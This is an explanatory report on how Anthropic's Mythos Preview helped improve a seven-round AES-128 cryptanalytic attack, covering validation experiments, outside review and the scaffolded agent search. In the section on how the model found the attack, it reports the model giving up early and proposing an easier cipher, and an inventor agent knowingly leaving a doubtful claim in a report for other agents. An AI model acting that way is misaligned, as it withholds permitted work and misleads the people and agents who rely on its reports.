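Nasr and Carlini used a miniature AES to check that the attack's steps work together. The cipher comes from a family of test ciphers that Carlos Cid, Sean Murphy and Matthew Robshaw designed in 2005. It has seven rounds with the same four operations in each, but its state is a square of two rows and two columns, and each cell holds six bits instead of eight. The block and the key are therefore each 24 bits long. Brute force needs at most 16.8 million trials, far less work than building the attack's table of 71 billion entries, so the attack is useful here only as a test.

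They built the complete table in 77 minutes and attacked eight random keys. The program recovered all eight, using one to three groups of 4,096 chosen plaintexts per key. Six of the 14 groups contained no right pair and, as expected, yielded no key.

To save space, the program kept the table in a Bloom filter, which never misses a stored item but sometimes matches one that was not stored. Lookups produced a match 4.60 per cent of the time, and the predicted rate for random fingerprints was 4.59 per cent. So wrong guesses in the complete attack behaved like random ones, at least at this scale.

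In a second run, Nasr and Carlini attacked 50 keys with both the new method and the 2013 one. Both methods recovered all 50 keys. The new attack made an average of 21.5 million lookups per key, and the 2013 attack made 1.37 billion, which is 64 times as many. A six-bit cell has 64 possible values, so removing one guessed cell should reduce the lookups by this factor. Unlike the processor timings, this comparison does not depend on how well the programs were written.

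The bridge's fingerprint also caused many more false matches than the multiset in the 2013 attack. When Nasr and Carlini stored exact fingerprints instead of the Bloom filter, about one lookup in 5,700 gave a false match, compared with one in 230 million for the multiset. The program rejected all of the false matches.

The miniature cannot confirm the probabilities for full-size AES, because its table and fingerprint are much smaller. It also tests only the canonical form, since the ratio fingerprint would have just 24 bits in such a small field. It follows the simpler version of the 2013 attack, so it does not test the looser pattern of differences that reduces the data needed to 2^105.

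### Seven-round AES with two steps skipped

Nasr and Carlini also ran the attack on seven-round AES-128 with its real 128-bit key, skipping the two steps that nobody can carry out at full scale. They used their knowledge of the key to pick a suitable reference message instead of searching 2^105 plaintexts for a right pair. They also used the message's true internal values to compute the one table entry that should match, instead of building the whole table.

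From then on, the program had only the information a real attacker would have. For each key, it tested about 16,600 combinations of guesses for the outer key bytes, only one of them correct, and looked up both versions of the fingerprint. After finding a match, it recovered the sixth-round key byte, worked out the rest of the last round key and ran the key derivation backward to the master key. It recovered all 50 random keys, and a trial encryption confirmed each one.

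These results are good evidence that the extra zero works. About half of all right pairs need it, so without it the program should have failed on roughly half the keys. None of the 50 keys happened to produce a zero reference value, the one case in 256 where the attack must fail.

The run provides much less evidence about false matches. The full table would give each wrong guess 2^89 fingerprints to match by accident, but the run leaves out the table, which removes that risk. The program made about 1.66 million lookups and found no false matches, so the step that rejects them in the full-size attack had none to reject. As Nasr and Carlini acknowledge, this part of the argument depends on the separate measurements of the fingerprint.

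They also checked some of the optimisations that reduce the work the attack requires. They recomputed almost 63 million values that the program had assembled from stored partial results while building the table, and every one agreed. On 160,000 pairs of real AES data, preparing the stored results for the search took an average of 0.4884 lookups per value, matching the calculated figure.

### What the Lean proof covers

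Nasr and Carlini also supply a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. It shows that if 255 bytes are chosen uniformly at random, the probability that their canonical form is in any given set of stored canonical forms is at most the size of the set times 2^-200.

The proof first bounds how many lists of 255 bytes can lead to the same string of 256 bits. At most 65,280 strings share a canonical form, one for each combination of scale and shift, so the first bound also limits how many lists can share a canonical form. This rules out a hidden structural flaw, such as a large family of unrelated lists with the same canonical form.

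If the attack stored complete canonical forms, the expected number of false matches over all 2^88 steps would be at most 2^-23, or about one in eight million, by the theorem. But the table stores only the first 13 of each form's 32 bytes, so about one wrong lookup in 4,096 matches by chance, giving roughly 2^77 false matches over the whole attack. The attack can handle that many because it checks each match, but the theorem does not apply to these false matches.

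The theorem also assumes random bytes, while the bytes in the attack come from decrypting AES ciphertexts with a wrong key. This assumption is standard, and the 2010 and 2013 attacks also rely on it. The main evidence for it here is the experiment with 2^32 guesses. The formal statement covers only lists of 255 values, not the version with the extra zero.

In their overview of the attack, Nasr and Carlini present the Lean work as a proof that the attack rejects wrong keys with high probability. They later describe it more accurately, conceding that the estimate of false matches rests on measurements. The walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* says the Lean theorem checks the bridge identity, but the theorem does not contain that identity.

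Matthew Green, who had called the attack a small increment in knowledge, warned about this kind of problem on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but its value depends on how the theorem is worded, and judging the wording often takes a human expert.

### Who outside Anthropic has checked it?

Anthropic wrote that it had consulted academics to confirm that its findings were valid. The statement covers both the HAWK and AES attacks and includes no details of what the academics checked.

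Nasr and Carlini thank six cryptographers for comments on an early draft: Orr Dunkelman, Patrick Derbez, Jérémy Jean, Eyal Ronen, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir. All six have worked on attacks on reduced-round AES. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir wrote the 2010 attack, and Derbez and Jean wrote the 2013 one with a third author. Ronen has worked with Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir on other such attacks.

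These readers would probably have noticed if the new attack misused their own work. But commenting on a draft can mean anything from correcting a citation to checking every calculation, and Nasr and Carlini do not report what the six concluded. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir do not appear to have commented publicly on the attack.

Neither Aumasson nor Green said he had checked the AES result. Aumasson welcomed it because new AES results are rare, and Green cautioned that specialists might disagree with his assessment.

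The closest thing to independent support is the paper by Bao and colleagues, who also used the inversion in the S-box to improve the 2013 attack. They remarked that researchers had surprisingly overlooked its usefulness for attacks of this kind. Their work makes the general idea more credible, but it does not verify Mythos Preview's fingerprint or the 2^89.3 estimate.

Outsiders could confirm the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack because it recovers actual keys for a weakened version of the scheme. According to Ivezic (2026), in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, HAWK's designers helped verify the attack, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon reported within hours that he had independently confirmed it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable confirmation of the AES attack.

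Nasr and Carlini have released the code for their experiments, so other researchers can repeat the 2^32 guesses for more keys, rerun the miniature attack and look for programming errors. Writing a new program from the paper's description would be a stronger test, because rerunning the original code would repeat any mistakes in it. For one part of the attack, Nasr and Carlini used two independent implementations to check how often the fingerprint's special cases occur.

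### Checking took longer than finding

Mythos Preview produced the core idea in tens of hours, but Anthropic reports that two researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month gaining confidence in the attack and writing the paper. They were not experts in cryptography and had to learn much of the subject first, so specialists might have needed less time. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have produced the paper about ten times faster if a computer could have checked the attack without running it.

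Green argues on Cryptography Engineering that verification is now the bottleneck in this kind of research. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real. People can quickly confirm an attack that runs, a counterexample they can compute or a machine-checked proof of a well-understood theorem. Experts still have to spend a long time checking the details of most other results, including improvements like the one on AES.

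Anthropic's experience with another cipher supports him. Mythos Preview also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had studied it for less time than the AES attack and had not yet worked out exactly how much data it needs, but was much more confident that it was correct, because anyone can choose a random key and see whether the program finds it.

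*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* describes two proposals cryptographers made on a NIST forum after the announcement. Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on smaller targets. Apon called for a common standard for judging such claims, because there will soon be too many for human reviewers. He wanted to model it on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong.

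The AES attack meets Saarinen's standard because it works on the miniature cipher. That standard would expose attacks that do not work at all, but it would be less effective at exposing attacks that work but take more steps than claimed. The defect in the ratio fingerprint, for example, would have slowed the attack without stopping it from finding the key, and it was discovered only because Nasr and Carlini measured billions of fingerprints.

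Nasr and Carlini therefore propose that cryptographers express their attack techniques in a formal language that a computer can check. Aumasson agrees, and complains that too many papers invent their own notation for essentially the same method. With a shared language, a computer could verify the algebra, the handling of special cases and the operation count. Proving that wrong guesses behave like random ones would be much harder, because that is a claim about AES itself, and cryptographers have assumed it without proof throughout this family of attacks.

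## Why does full AES-128 stay secure?

The attack works on only seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and even then it needs more data than anyone could produce. Either limit alone would protect users, because a practical seven-round attack would still not break the full cipher, and nobody could run a ten-round attack that needed this much data.

### What an eighth round would add

The attacker has to work back from the ciphertexts to the one byte that the table describes. The number of key bytes this takes grows quickly with the number of rounds in between:

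| Rounds after the table | Key bytes needed to undo them |
|---|---|
| 1 (five-round attack) | 1 |
| 2 (seven-round attack) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 3 | 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 |

Column mixing increases the number of key bytes the attacker must guess with each added round. To undo it for one byte, the attacker needs all four bytes of a column, and row shifting has scattered those four across different columns. One round further out, the attacker therefore needs the whole state and all 16 bytes of the last round key. Guessing that key alone takes as many trials as brute force.

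In the seven-round attack, the attacker avoids most of the guessing because he can recognise promising pairs by their ciphertexts, which agree in 12 of 16 bytes. Another round at the end would normally spread the difference within a pair to all 16 bytes, so he could no longer tell from the ciphertexts which pairs to keep. Adding a round at the start also makes the attack harder, because he would then need the whole opening key to choose plaintexts that produce the right pattern.

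An attacker could instead try to make the table cover five rounds. But a fifth round, like the fourth, would add a full 16-byte state to the bytes that determine a sequence, and could multiply the number of table entries by as much as 2^128. Attacks on AES-192 and AES-256 can do some of this extra work and still be faster than brute force, which takes much longer against those versions.

The Möbius bridge saves only one byte of guessing, which is far too little to extend the attack by another round. Other techniques have also stopped at seven rounds. The August 2026 survey by Sun and colleagues lists three kinds of chosen-plaintext attack that recover AES-128 keys from seven rounds (meet-in-the-middle, impossible differentials and related differentials) and none that reaches eight.

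### The cost of attacking seven rounds

The attack needs 2^105 blocks of 16 bytes, or about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. A defender encrypting 10^15 blocks a second would take 1.3 billion years to encrypt that much data. At the speed Nasr and Carlini measured for processors with built-in AES instructions, that rate would need about 1.4 million processor cores running at 4 GHz, all using the same secret key.

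| Task | Encryptions | Time at 10^15 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the chosen plaintexts | 2^105 | 1.3 billion years |
| The 2013 search | 2^99 | 20 million years |
| The new search, cautious count | 2^91.4 | 100,000 years |
| The new search, lowest count | 2^89.3 | 24,000 years |
| Brute force | 2^128 | 11 million billion years |

The search times are too low for these machines, because their built-in AES instructions do little to speed up the attack's other calculations. Based on the measured cycle counts, the same cores would take about 1.8 million years to build the table and run the new search.

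An attacker with enough money could shorten the search by buying more processors, but this would not speed up the data collection. The plaintexts have to be encrypted under a key that only the defender has, so the speed of the defender's equipment is the limit. The defender would have to let that equipment encrypt the attacker's plaintexts for more than half a billion years.

The table is also far too large to store. Its 1.6 × 10^28 bytes would fill about 540 trillion 30-terabyte hard drives, or about 65,000 for every person alive.

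Real systems encrypt far less data under one key than the attack needs. TLS 1.3 is the protocol that protects most web traffic, and AES-GCM is the most common way of using AES on the web. The 2018 standard for TLS 1.3 gives a limit of about 24 million full-size records for each AES-GCM key. That is roughly 390 gigabytes, or 2^34.5 blocks, and the attack needs more than 10^21 times as much data.

Protocols limit how much data they encrypt under one key because, among 2^64 random 128-bit blocks, there is a good chance that two are identical. In some common ways of using a block cipher, such a match reveals something about the messages, even if the cipher is perfect. The seven-round attack needs 2.2 trillion groups of 2^64 plaintexts, and a well-designed protocol would change the key long before the attacker had collected the first group.

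The attacker also needs to choose the blocks that enter the cipher, which many systems do not allow. AES-GCM, for example, encrypts a series of counter values and XORs the results with the message, so an attacker who chooses the message still does not choose what AES encrypts.

In the mailing-list discussion *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Callas (2026) dismissed the attack partly because of its data requirement, which he said was "not going to happen in our space-time continuum".

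### The attack on all ten rounds

The best attack on full AES-128 with a single unknown key dates from 2011. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger estimated that it takes about 2^126.1 encryptions, compared with 2^128 for brute force. The attacker also needs the decryptions of up to 2^88 ciphertexts of their choice. In 2015 Biaoshuai Tao and Hongjun Wu lowered the time by around a tenth, to about 2^126.0.

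The attack divides the 2^128 possible keys into 2^112 groups of 65,536. For each group, it builds a biclique, which links each of 256 states inside the cipher to each of 256 ciphertexts, with one key per link. The attacker can build all 65,536 links from about 512 partial computations, because the changes that produce the different states do not interfere with those that produce the different ciphertexts. For the rounds that the biclique does not cover, the attacker saves intermediate results and recomputes only the bytes that differ from one key to the next.

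The attacker still tests every key, but each test takes about a quarter of the work of an encryption. At 10^15 encryptions a second, the attack would take about 3 million billion years instead of 11 million billion. The method has little room for improvement because it can only reduce the work per test, and the attacker must still test 2^128 keys.

Related-key attacks work against all rounds of AES-192 and AES-256 by exploiting the way those versions derive their round keys. Nobody has extended these attacks to all ten rounds of AES-128. They also require related keys, and an attacker has none if the system generates its keys independently.

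Cryptographers regard the way AES derives its round keys as its weak point. In *Our comments on Rijndael-256-256 and similar ciphers*, Avanzi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) advised NIST against standardising a version of Rijndael with larger blocks, partly because it would keep this old procedure. They called the procedure a weak design but considered the round itself still strong.

### Are symmetric ciphers too irregular to unravel?

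Matthew Green and Aumasson argue that AI is unlikely to break established symmetric ciphers because these ciphers are so irregular. Green says each operation is quick and easy to apply, but the result of many rounds is very hard to untangle. He doubts that many more hours of AI work will change that.

Aumasson gives his own BLAKE3 as an example of a design without the clean structure that public-key schemes need. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations. XOR and ordinary addition each look irregular in the other's algebra, so neither algebra describes the whole design.

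He also argues that almost all attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, in the broad sense that they look for input patterns that produce unusual output patterns. Researchers have studied this area so thoroughly that he thinks AI is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack. The work is also partly experimental. Cryptanalysts often measure a bias without understanding why it exists, and he expects this to make the task harder for a language model.

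Aumasson's claim that symmetric ciphers have no mathematical structure is too strong for AES, which fits it less well than BLAKE3 does. The Möbius bridge exploits the formula behind the AES S-box, and column mixing uses arithmetic in the same finite field. The key schedule also has more structure than it appears to. Avanzi's team cites the discovery by Leurent and his co-author that a suitable linear transformation splits it into four separate 32-bit parts. Aumasson allows exceptions to his rule, such as the hash function Poseidon, but he does not list AES among them.

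Cryptographers have long worried about this structure. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk showed that 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns can describe AES-128, and they proposed a method for solving such systems that might have threatened the full cipher. Later researchers found that the method did not work as hoped, and the equations remain far too hard to solve.

The bridge is more limited and uses the S-box formula at a single point. Mythos Preview tried to follow a related pattern through the cipher but got no further than two rounds. The rest of the attack relies on how AES spreads differences, and would work about as well with another S-box of similar quality.

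The individual parts of AES are regular, and an attacker can exploit that regularity over a few rounds, but nobody has found a way to do so over many rounds. This conclusion rests on failed attempts, so a new technique could overturn it.

Mathematicians can prove part of AES's security against particular kinds of attack. Dinur (2025), in *New Techniques for Analyzing Differentials with Application to AES*, studied the probability that a given difference between two inputs leads to a given difference between the outputs. He showed that after eight rounds this probability is within about two per cent of what a random permutation would give, for any pair of differences. An attacker who relies on a single unusually likely difference would therefore have almost no bias to exploit.

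The result assumes independent round keys, which AES does not have. It also does not cover attacks like the one on seven rounds, which group many possible differences into one pattern and compare 256 messages at a time. Dinur also proved the stronger property that AES treats any two inputs almost as a random permutation would, but his proof needs 40 rounds.

### Does it matter that the model found nothing stronger?

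Aumasson suggests that the most significant result may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack on AES, let alone one on the full cipher. A capable model spent about a billion output tokens on the problem, and its best idea improved an attack that remains impractical. Its attack on LEA also stops well short of the full cipher, as does an attack that Anthropic reports on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the AES competition.

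But this was one search by one model, and it was not aimed at the full cipher. According to Anthropic's record, the model's instructions in the session that produced the bridge were to invent a new family of attacks on six-round AES-128. In the published prompts, the researcher set seven rounds as the goal. A search for a better seven-round attack might turn up an idea that reaches eight, but its failure to do so is weaker evidence that no such idea exists than a failed, determined attempt at eight rounds would be.

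The search also shows that a negative result can be misleading. In early runs, Mythos Preview concluded that there was nothing easy to find on five, six or seven rounds and suggested switching to another cipher. It found the bridge only after the researcher insisted that it keep going. If he had accepted the earlier answer, that result would have counted as evidence that the 2013 attack could not be improved.

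Human cryptographers' failure to reach eight rounds in 26 years is much better evidence, because many people tried many methods. Further unsuccessful searches by other models would add to it. CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic developed with academic researchers, includes tasks on both full and shortened versions of AES. Anthropic warns against assuming that models will stop improving, so a model's failure in 2026 is weak evidence of what a later model could do.

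### Official responses and signs of trouble

No standards body, including NIST, appears to have issued a statement about AES since the July announcement. Anthropic had shared advance copies of its work with the US government and industry partners. It also coordinated with HAWK's designers to announce the attack on HAWK on NIST's public mailing list. NIST had much less reason to respond to the AES result, which requires no change to the standard or to any product.

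An attack on eight rounds of AES-128 would be concerning if it were clearly faster than brute force and needed much less than the full codebook. It would shrink the security margin to two rounds. More importantly, it would mean someone had found a way around the extra layer of column mixing, and other researchers would immediately try the same idea on nine rounds.

A sharp fall in D on seven rounds would also matter. Even the balanced variant of the new attack needs about 2^96 plaintexts. If an attack needed only 2^50, with a similar reduction in time and memory, seven-round AES would be close to breakable in practice. The full cipher would still have three more rounds, but designs that use shortened AES as a component could become insecure.

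Even if someone found an eight-round attack, its first version would almost certainly be far from practical, so users would probably have plenty of time to move to AES-256, which is already part of the standard and widely supported. AES-256 has 14 rounds, and the best attacks on it with a single unknown key, apart from accelerated brute force, reach ten.

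## How did the model find the attack, and what does that show about AI in cryptanalysis?

An Anthropic researcher first built a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run experiments, keep notes and start other agents. Here, the agents were copies of Mythos Preview working on separate parts of the problem. The scaffold let the model propose a hypothesis about AES, write a program to test it and drop the idea if the test failed. The researcher then asked for an attack better than the best published ones. One agent's review of the others' work is dated 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced the model, so the search had begun by then.

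### From "genuinely hard" to seven rounds

At first the model would not work on the problem. According to Anthropic, the early runs ended with the model writing that five and six rounds of AES-128 were "just genuinely hard" and that the researcher would have to change the target to get a different outcome.

The researcher answered that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and that the models needed a lot of prompting. The message contained no cryptography, but it led Mythos Preview to rewrite its own setup so that the agents would look for new ideas. They soon found some that could help attack six-round AES-128.

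The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" and added that the whole point was to beat existing approaches. Seven rounds may have been the better target. Human cryptographers had improved the six-round record in 2024, while the seven-round attack of Derbez, Fouque and Jean had stood since 2013.

Over the next three days the model produced several hundred million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The researcher sent only three substantive messages in that time:

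- A few hours in, the agents were still trying simple attacks. The researcher told the model to work like a top researcher and find new ones.
- The next morning, it proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing.
- That night, the researcher repeated that the aim was a hard result and not low-hanging fruit.

The key idea came after about three days, and the agents spent a few more days turning it into the attack that Nasr and Carlini describe. By then, the agents had produced about a billion tokens of output, roughly the length of several thousand long novels. This cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for access to its models.

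### The session that produced the idea

Anthropic published an edited record of the session in which the bridge originated. The record includes every action but summarises the programs and their output. The original search was probably messier than this record.

The agent in this session had the role of "inventor". It had 24 hours, 30 processor cores and a program that used a secret key to encrypt or decrypt any data the agent chose. It could check a guessed key only 16 times, so it could not use the checks to search for the key. It also had a table of the best published attacks, three research papers and the notes of earlier agents.

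Those notes were discouraging. None of the roughly 200 variants of known six-round attacks that the agents had tried beat the published record in data, time or memory. Another agent, acting as critic, had reviewed a batch of twelve agents and concluded that none had improved the record for any number of rounds. Six of their reports had independently shown that attacks descended from the Square attack could not beat brute force on seven rounds. One agent had checked all 16 places where a seven-round meet-in-the-middle attack could compare its values, and counted 12 key bytes to guess for each.

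The inventor's instructions therefore excluded the five established families of attack as its main approach. One of these families uses large precomputed tables and includes the meet-in-the-middle attack that the bridge eventually improved. According to the instructions, each family had begun when someone followed a new quantity through a cipher, such as the difference between two texts or the sum of a whole set of them. The agent had to find another such quantity and measure how many rounds it survived, but it did not have to beat any record.

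It began by reading the work of four earlier inventors, to avoid repeating them. All four had studied patterns built from XORs, bits and counts. One had used the properties of field inversion to explain a pattern after three rounds, but none had looked for quantities based on multiplication in the AES field. The agent then went through more than a dozen candidates, including these:

- **Fixed points.** These are blocks that a cipher encrypts to themselves. The agent rejected them because comparing an input with an output depends on how one chooses to write the bytes, and because repeating the encryption, which the related idea of cycles requires, has no natural meaning in terms of rounds.
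- **Larger and smaller.** One could ask whether a larger plaintext tends to give a larger ciphertext. But a finite field has no natural order, so there is no reason for such a pattern to survive.
- **Squaring.** In the AES field, the square of a sum is the sum of the squares, and squaring also works smoothly with inversion. If the S-box consisted of inversion alone, squaring the plaintext, the key and the cipher's constants would square the ciphertext. The S-box's linear map L prevents this.
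- **Ratios.** Inversion turns the ratio of two bytes into its inverse, which is easy to follow. However, researchers had published this idea in 2002, and it belonged to one of the excluded families.
- **XOR and product together.** Inversion changes this pair of numbers in a predictable way. But the pair determines the two bytes, just as a sum of 8 and a product of 15 can only come from 3 and 5. Following it is no simpler than following the bytes themselves.

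From the last failure the agent concluded that a useful quantity has to discard some information. It also has to survive key addition and inversion. Repeating those two operations with suitable keys can turn any three different values into any other three, so no informative quantity computed from three values can survive both. The smallest possible number is four, which led the agent to the cross-ratio:

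(a ⊕ c)(b ⊕ d) / ((a ⊕ d)(b ⊕ c))

Inverting four values doesn't change their cross-ratio, as we can check with ordinary numbers. With subtraction in place of XOR, 1, 2, 3 and 6 have the cross-ratio (−2 × −4)/(−5 × −1), or 8/5. Their inverses, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, give (2/3 × 1/3)/(5/6 × 1/6), which is also 8/5.

The agent deduced that the pattern should last two rounds, then wrote a program to check. In 1,000 trials with random keys, the four bytes that varied after the first round always shared a cross-ratio. After the second round, the four bytes in each column always shared one. The agent found no pattern from the third round on.

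### A false signal and an unfinished idea

At one point the agent seemed to have found a deeper pattern. After three, four and five rounds, the cross-ratio of four output bytes equalled that of the input bytes about 1.17 per cent of the time, three times the 0.39 per cent expected by chance. A careless researcher might have mistaken this for a weakness in five-round AES.

The agent repeated the measurement with a random function in place of AES and got the same 1.17 per cent. It then found the error in its program, which sometimes picked the same byte twice. Any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so certain repeats produced a cross-ratio of 1 on both sides. These repeats accounted for exactly the extra 0.78 percentage points.

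The model was less careful with its written report, where it told later agents that the cross-ratio could be used to get past both of the last two round keys. On a final check, it worked out that in practice this holds only for the last key. It considered correcting the sentence but left it in, judging it defensible on a charitable reading.

The session ended without an attack. The agent recorded structure across two rounds, short of its assigned goal of four, and argued that tracking a quantity through single bytes could not produce a new attack. It left four suggestions for others, including one to combine the fact that the last round key doesn't affect the cross-ratio with some other pattern inside the cipher.

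The Möbius bridge does something similar. It uses the same fact about inversion to get past an unknown key byte, and the 2013 table supplies the pattern inside the cipher. The inventor had noticed a useful property of the S-box, but later agents had to work out where to use it and how to compare the values when their order is unknown. Anthropic mentions many later sessions that refined and extended the idea but published only this session, so outsiders cannot trace how the cross-ratio led to the finished attack.

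An agent took a fresh look at the S-box because meet-in-the-middle attacks had been excluded, but its finding proved most useful in a meet-in-the-middle attack. Nothing in the inventor's instructions suggests that anyone had planned this.

### How autonomous was it?

Nasr and Carlini state in their abstract that a language model discovered the improvements autonomously, "fully end to end". Anthropic's post is less consistent, describing the work as "mostly", "almost entirely" and "fully" autonomous in different places.

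"Fully" is a fair description of Mythos Preview's role in the cryptography. The model produced the bridge, the shortcuts that made the bridge worthwhile, and the arguments that the attack is correct. None of the published prompts contains a technical hint, and the researchers were not cryptographers.

The model probably also directed some of the research. It had rewritten the setup that issued the inventor's instructions, which are fluent, detailed and full of cryptographic history, unlike the researcher's hurried messages. If the model wrote those instructions, it also thought of excluding the known families, which may have mattered more than any of the human prompts.

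The project also depended on people, who chose AES as the target and later chose seven rounds. They built the first scaffold and paid for the computing. They rejected the model's conclusion that there was nothing to find and refused to let it move to an easier cipher. At the end, they designed the numerical tests, decided the result was sound and prepared the paper.

Without the refusals, the model would have stopped or changed targets before it reached the bridge. The messages were simple enough for a short program to send at intervals, so this kind of persistence should be easy to automate. Knowing when to persist is harder. The researcher had no proof that a better attack existed, and the same insistence on another cipher might have used up another $100,000 without finding anything.

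Frank Denis, a developer of cryptographic software, regards the model as the researchers' tool. This makes sense as a view of responsibility, since people set the goal and answer for the paper. It fits the research itself less well, because people usually understand the method they use a tool for, and here the researchers had to study the field for weeks before they could judge what the model had done. Nasr and Carlini themselves write that it "feels uncomfortable" for people's main role to be checking a model's output.

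Anthropic's attack on HAWK involved more human help. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science, but not in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses, and gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. As with AES, the model nearly discarded the idea that worked. One agent dismissed it as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

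### HAWK, LEA and Serpent

AES was one of several targets. The table compares the four main results that Anthropic reported in July.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 time, 2^105 data | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 time, 2^105 data | No |
| HAWK-256, the small version | 2^64 | 2^38 | Yes |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 time, 2^98 plaintext pairs | Under an hour on a desktop computer, under 2^30 plaintexts | Yes |
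| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 time, more than 2^70 plaintext pairs | Practical, no figures given | Yes, according to Anthropic |

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the scheme's mathematics that roughly halves the effective key length. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would require doubling the key size, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

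Numerically, the LEA result is a much larger improvement than the one on AES. LEA is part of an international standard. The earlier 13-round attack needed more data than anyone could collect, and the new one needs about a billion plaintexts at most. Anthropic had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others or how far the attack extends to 14 rounds. The full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack breaks.

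The model also made smaller improvements, each less than a factor of ten, to attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

These results make it unlikely that the AES attack was just luck. However, Anthropic listed the attacks that worked without saying on how many ciphers the model found nothing, so it is unclear how often $100,000 of searching would produce a result worth publishing.

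A shared set of tests could help measure how well AI models do at cryptanalysis. Anthropic developed one, CryptanalysisBench, with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. It contains many ciphers on which other groups can test any model, and Anthropic plans to use it to track how successive models improve. Because every model is tested on the same ciphers, the results include the failures that a list of announced attacks would leave out.

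A benchmark that a computer can mark automatically will tend to favour practical attacks on weak or heavily shortened ciphers. An attack that recovers a key within a few hours is easy to score, but one like the attack on seven-round AES takes experts weeks to assess.

### Three assessments of the model's ability

Anthropic concluded that Claude, its family of models, can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The strongest evidence is that specialists developed the 2013 attack, and other specialists had failed for 13 years to improve its running time with the same amount of data.

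In their paper, Bao and colleagues improve the 2013 attack using the cross-ratio, which the inventor agent had also studied. Experienced cryptographers and the model therefore reached closely related ideas at about the same time. This supports the comparison with experts and suggests that people could have found the idea themselves.

The comparison with expert researchers holds less well for judgement. Experts choose promising problems and know roughly how far to trust their results. Mythos Preview gave up early on a problem it could solve, and its inventor agent declared a line of research closed when human cryptographers were about to publish on it. It also knowingly left a doubtful claim in a report that other agents would read. The agent did catch its own false signal, as a good experimenter would.

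Matthew Green accepted the results as real but considered the AES attack a small step, and the history of the discovery supports that view. The inventor's instructions were to find a new family of attacks as important as differential cryptanalysis. The agents instead improved an existing attack by removing one more guess, much as Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir had done at the other end of the cipher in 2010.

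The HAWK attack also completed an existing line of work. Earlier researchers had proved that a symmetry of this kind would make an attack possible but had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK, which the model then did. Anthropic has not yet published the details of the LEA and Serpent attacks. Those attacks could weaken Green's case if their methods turn out to be new.

Incremental work can still have large consequences. Filling gaps in earlier research made a theoretical AES attack somewhat faster, and the same kind of work probably ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard. The damage depends largely on how much earlier researchers have left to find, and they had left very little in AES.

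Jean-Philippe Aumasson predicted that language models will not break established symmetric ciphers. The July results do not contradict this, because all the attacks on block ciphers, including the practical ones, stop well short of the full number of rounds.

The results are harder to reconcile with two of his reasons, one of which is the irregularity of these ciphers. Mythos Preview's largest reported gain in data was on LEA, which combines additions, rotations and XORs, as his example BLAKE3 does. Salsa20 also combines these operations, but the gain there was small, so the evidence from such designs is mixed.

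Experimental work no longer looks like a serious obstacle for language models in cryptanalysis, although the full ciphers remain out of reach. The inventor session consisted largely of experiments. The agent wrote five test programs, compared its measurements with predictions and used random functions as a control. In November, AI agents also found a collision in a hash function built from seven-round AES, another task that involves a lot of trial and error.

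Anthropic warned that many ciphers in use that are less studied than AES might have important weaknesses that language models will soon be able to find. Aumasson's prediction covers established ciphers, so both could be right. The LEA attack gives the warning some support, since it turned an impossible attack on a standardised cipher into one that runs on a desktop. But none of the attacks announced in July breaks a cipher that anyone uses.

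One reason to take AI cryptanalysis seriously is how quickly it is improving. According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before the announcement. Searches for attacks are also becoming routine, and by July the company had already begun to examine other schemes.

### What if the broken cipher were in use?

The July results raised few disclosure problems. Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, before publication. Nobody was relying on HAWK, and the AES attack required no fixes.

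Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack that immediately affected real systems. It did not propose an answer, but called for academics, governments and companies to work one out together. It also announced a workshop for researchers on the role of language models in security and cryptography.

People who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. A broken cipher would be harder to handle this way. It may be built into chips, payment cards and other devices that nobody can update, and thousands of organisations may use it, with no one manufacturer to notify. Replacing it can take years, and even then attackers could still decrypt messages they had already recorded.

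Keeping a weakness secret for a long time would also be risky, because another group with a capable model might find it. A search on this scale costs about $100,000, which many governments and criminal groups could afford. The two improvements to the 2013 AES attack appeared a day apart, after 13 years without any. If two groups had found a flaw in a cipher in use that close together, and one had intended to exploit it, months of confidential preparation would not have protected users.

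Publishing early, on the other hand, would give everyone the attack before users could move to another cipher. The discoverer could instead announce that the cipher is unsafe but withhold the method. Users would then have to trust the claim unless outsiders had some way to check it. If the attack were practical, the discoverer could prove the claim by recovering keys that other people had chosen, without revealing how. An impractical attack, like the one on seven-round AES, could not be demonstrated this way.
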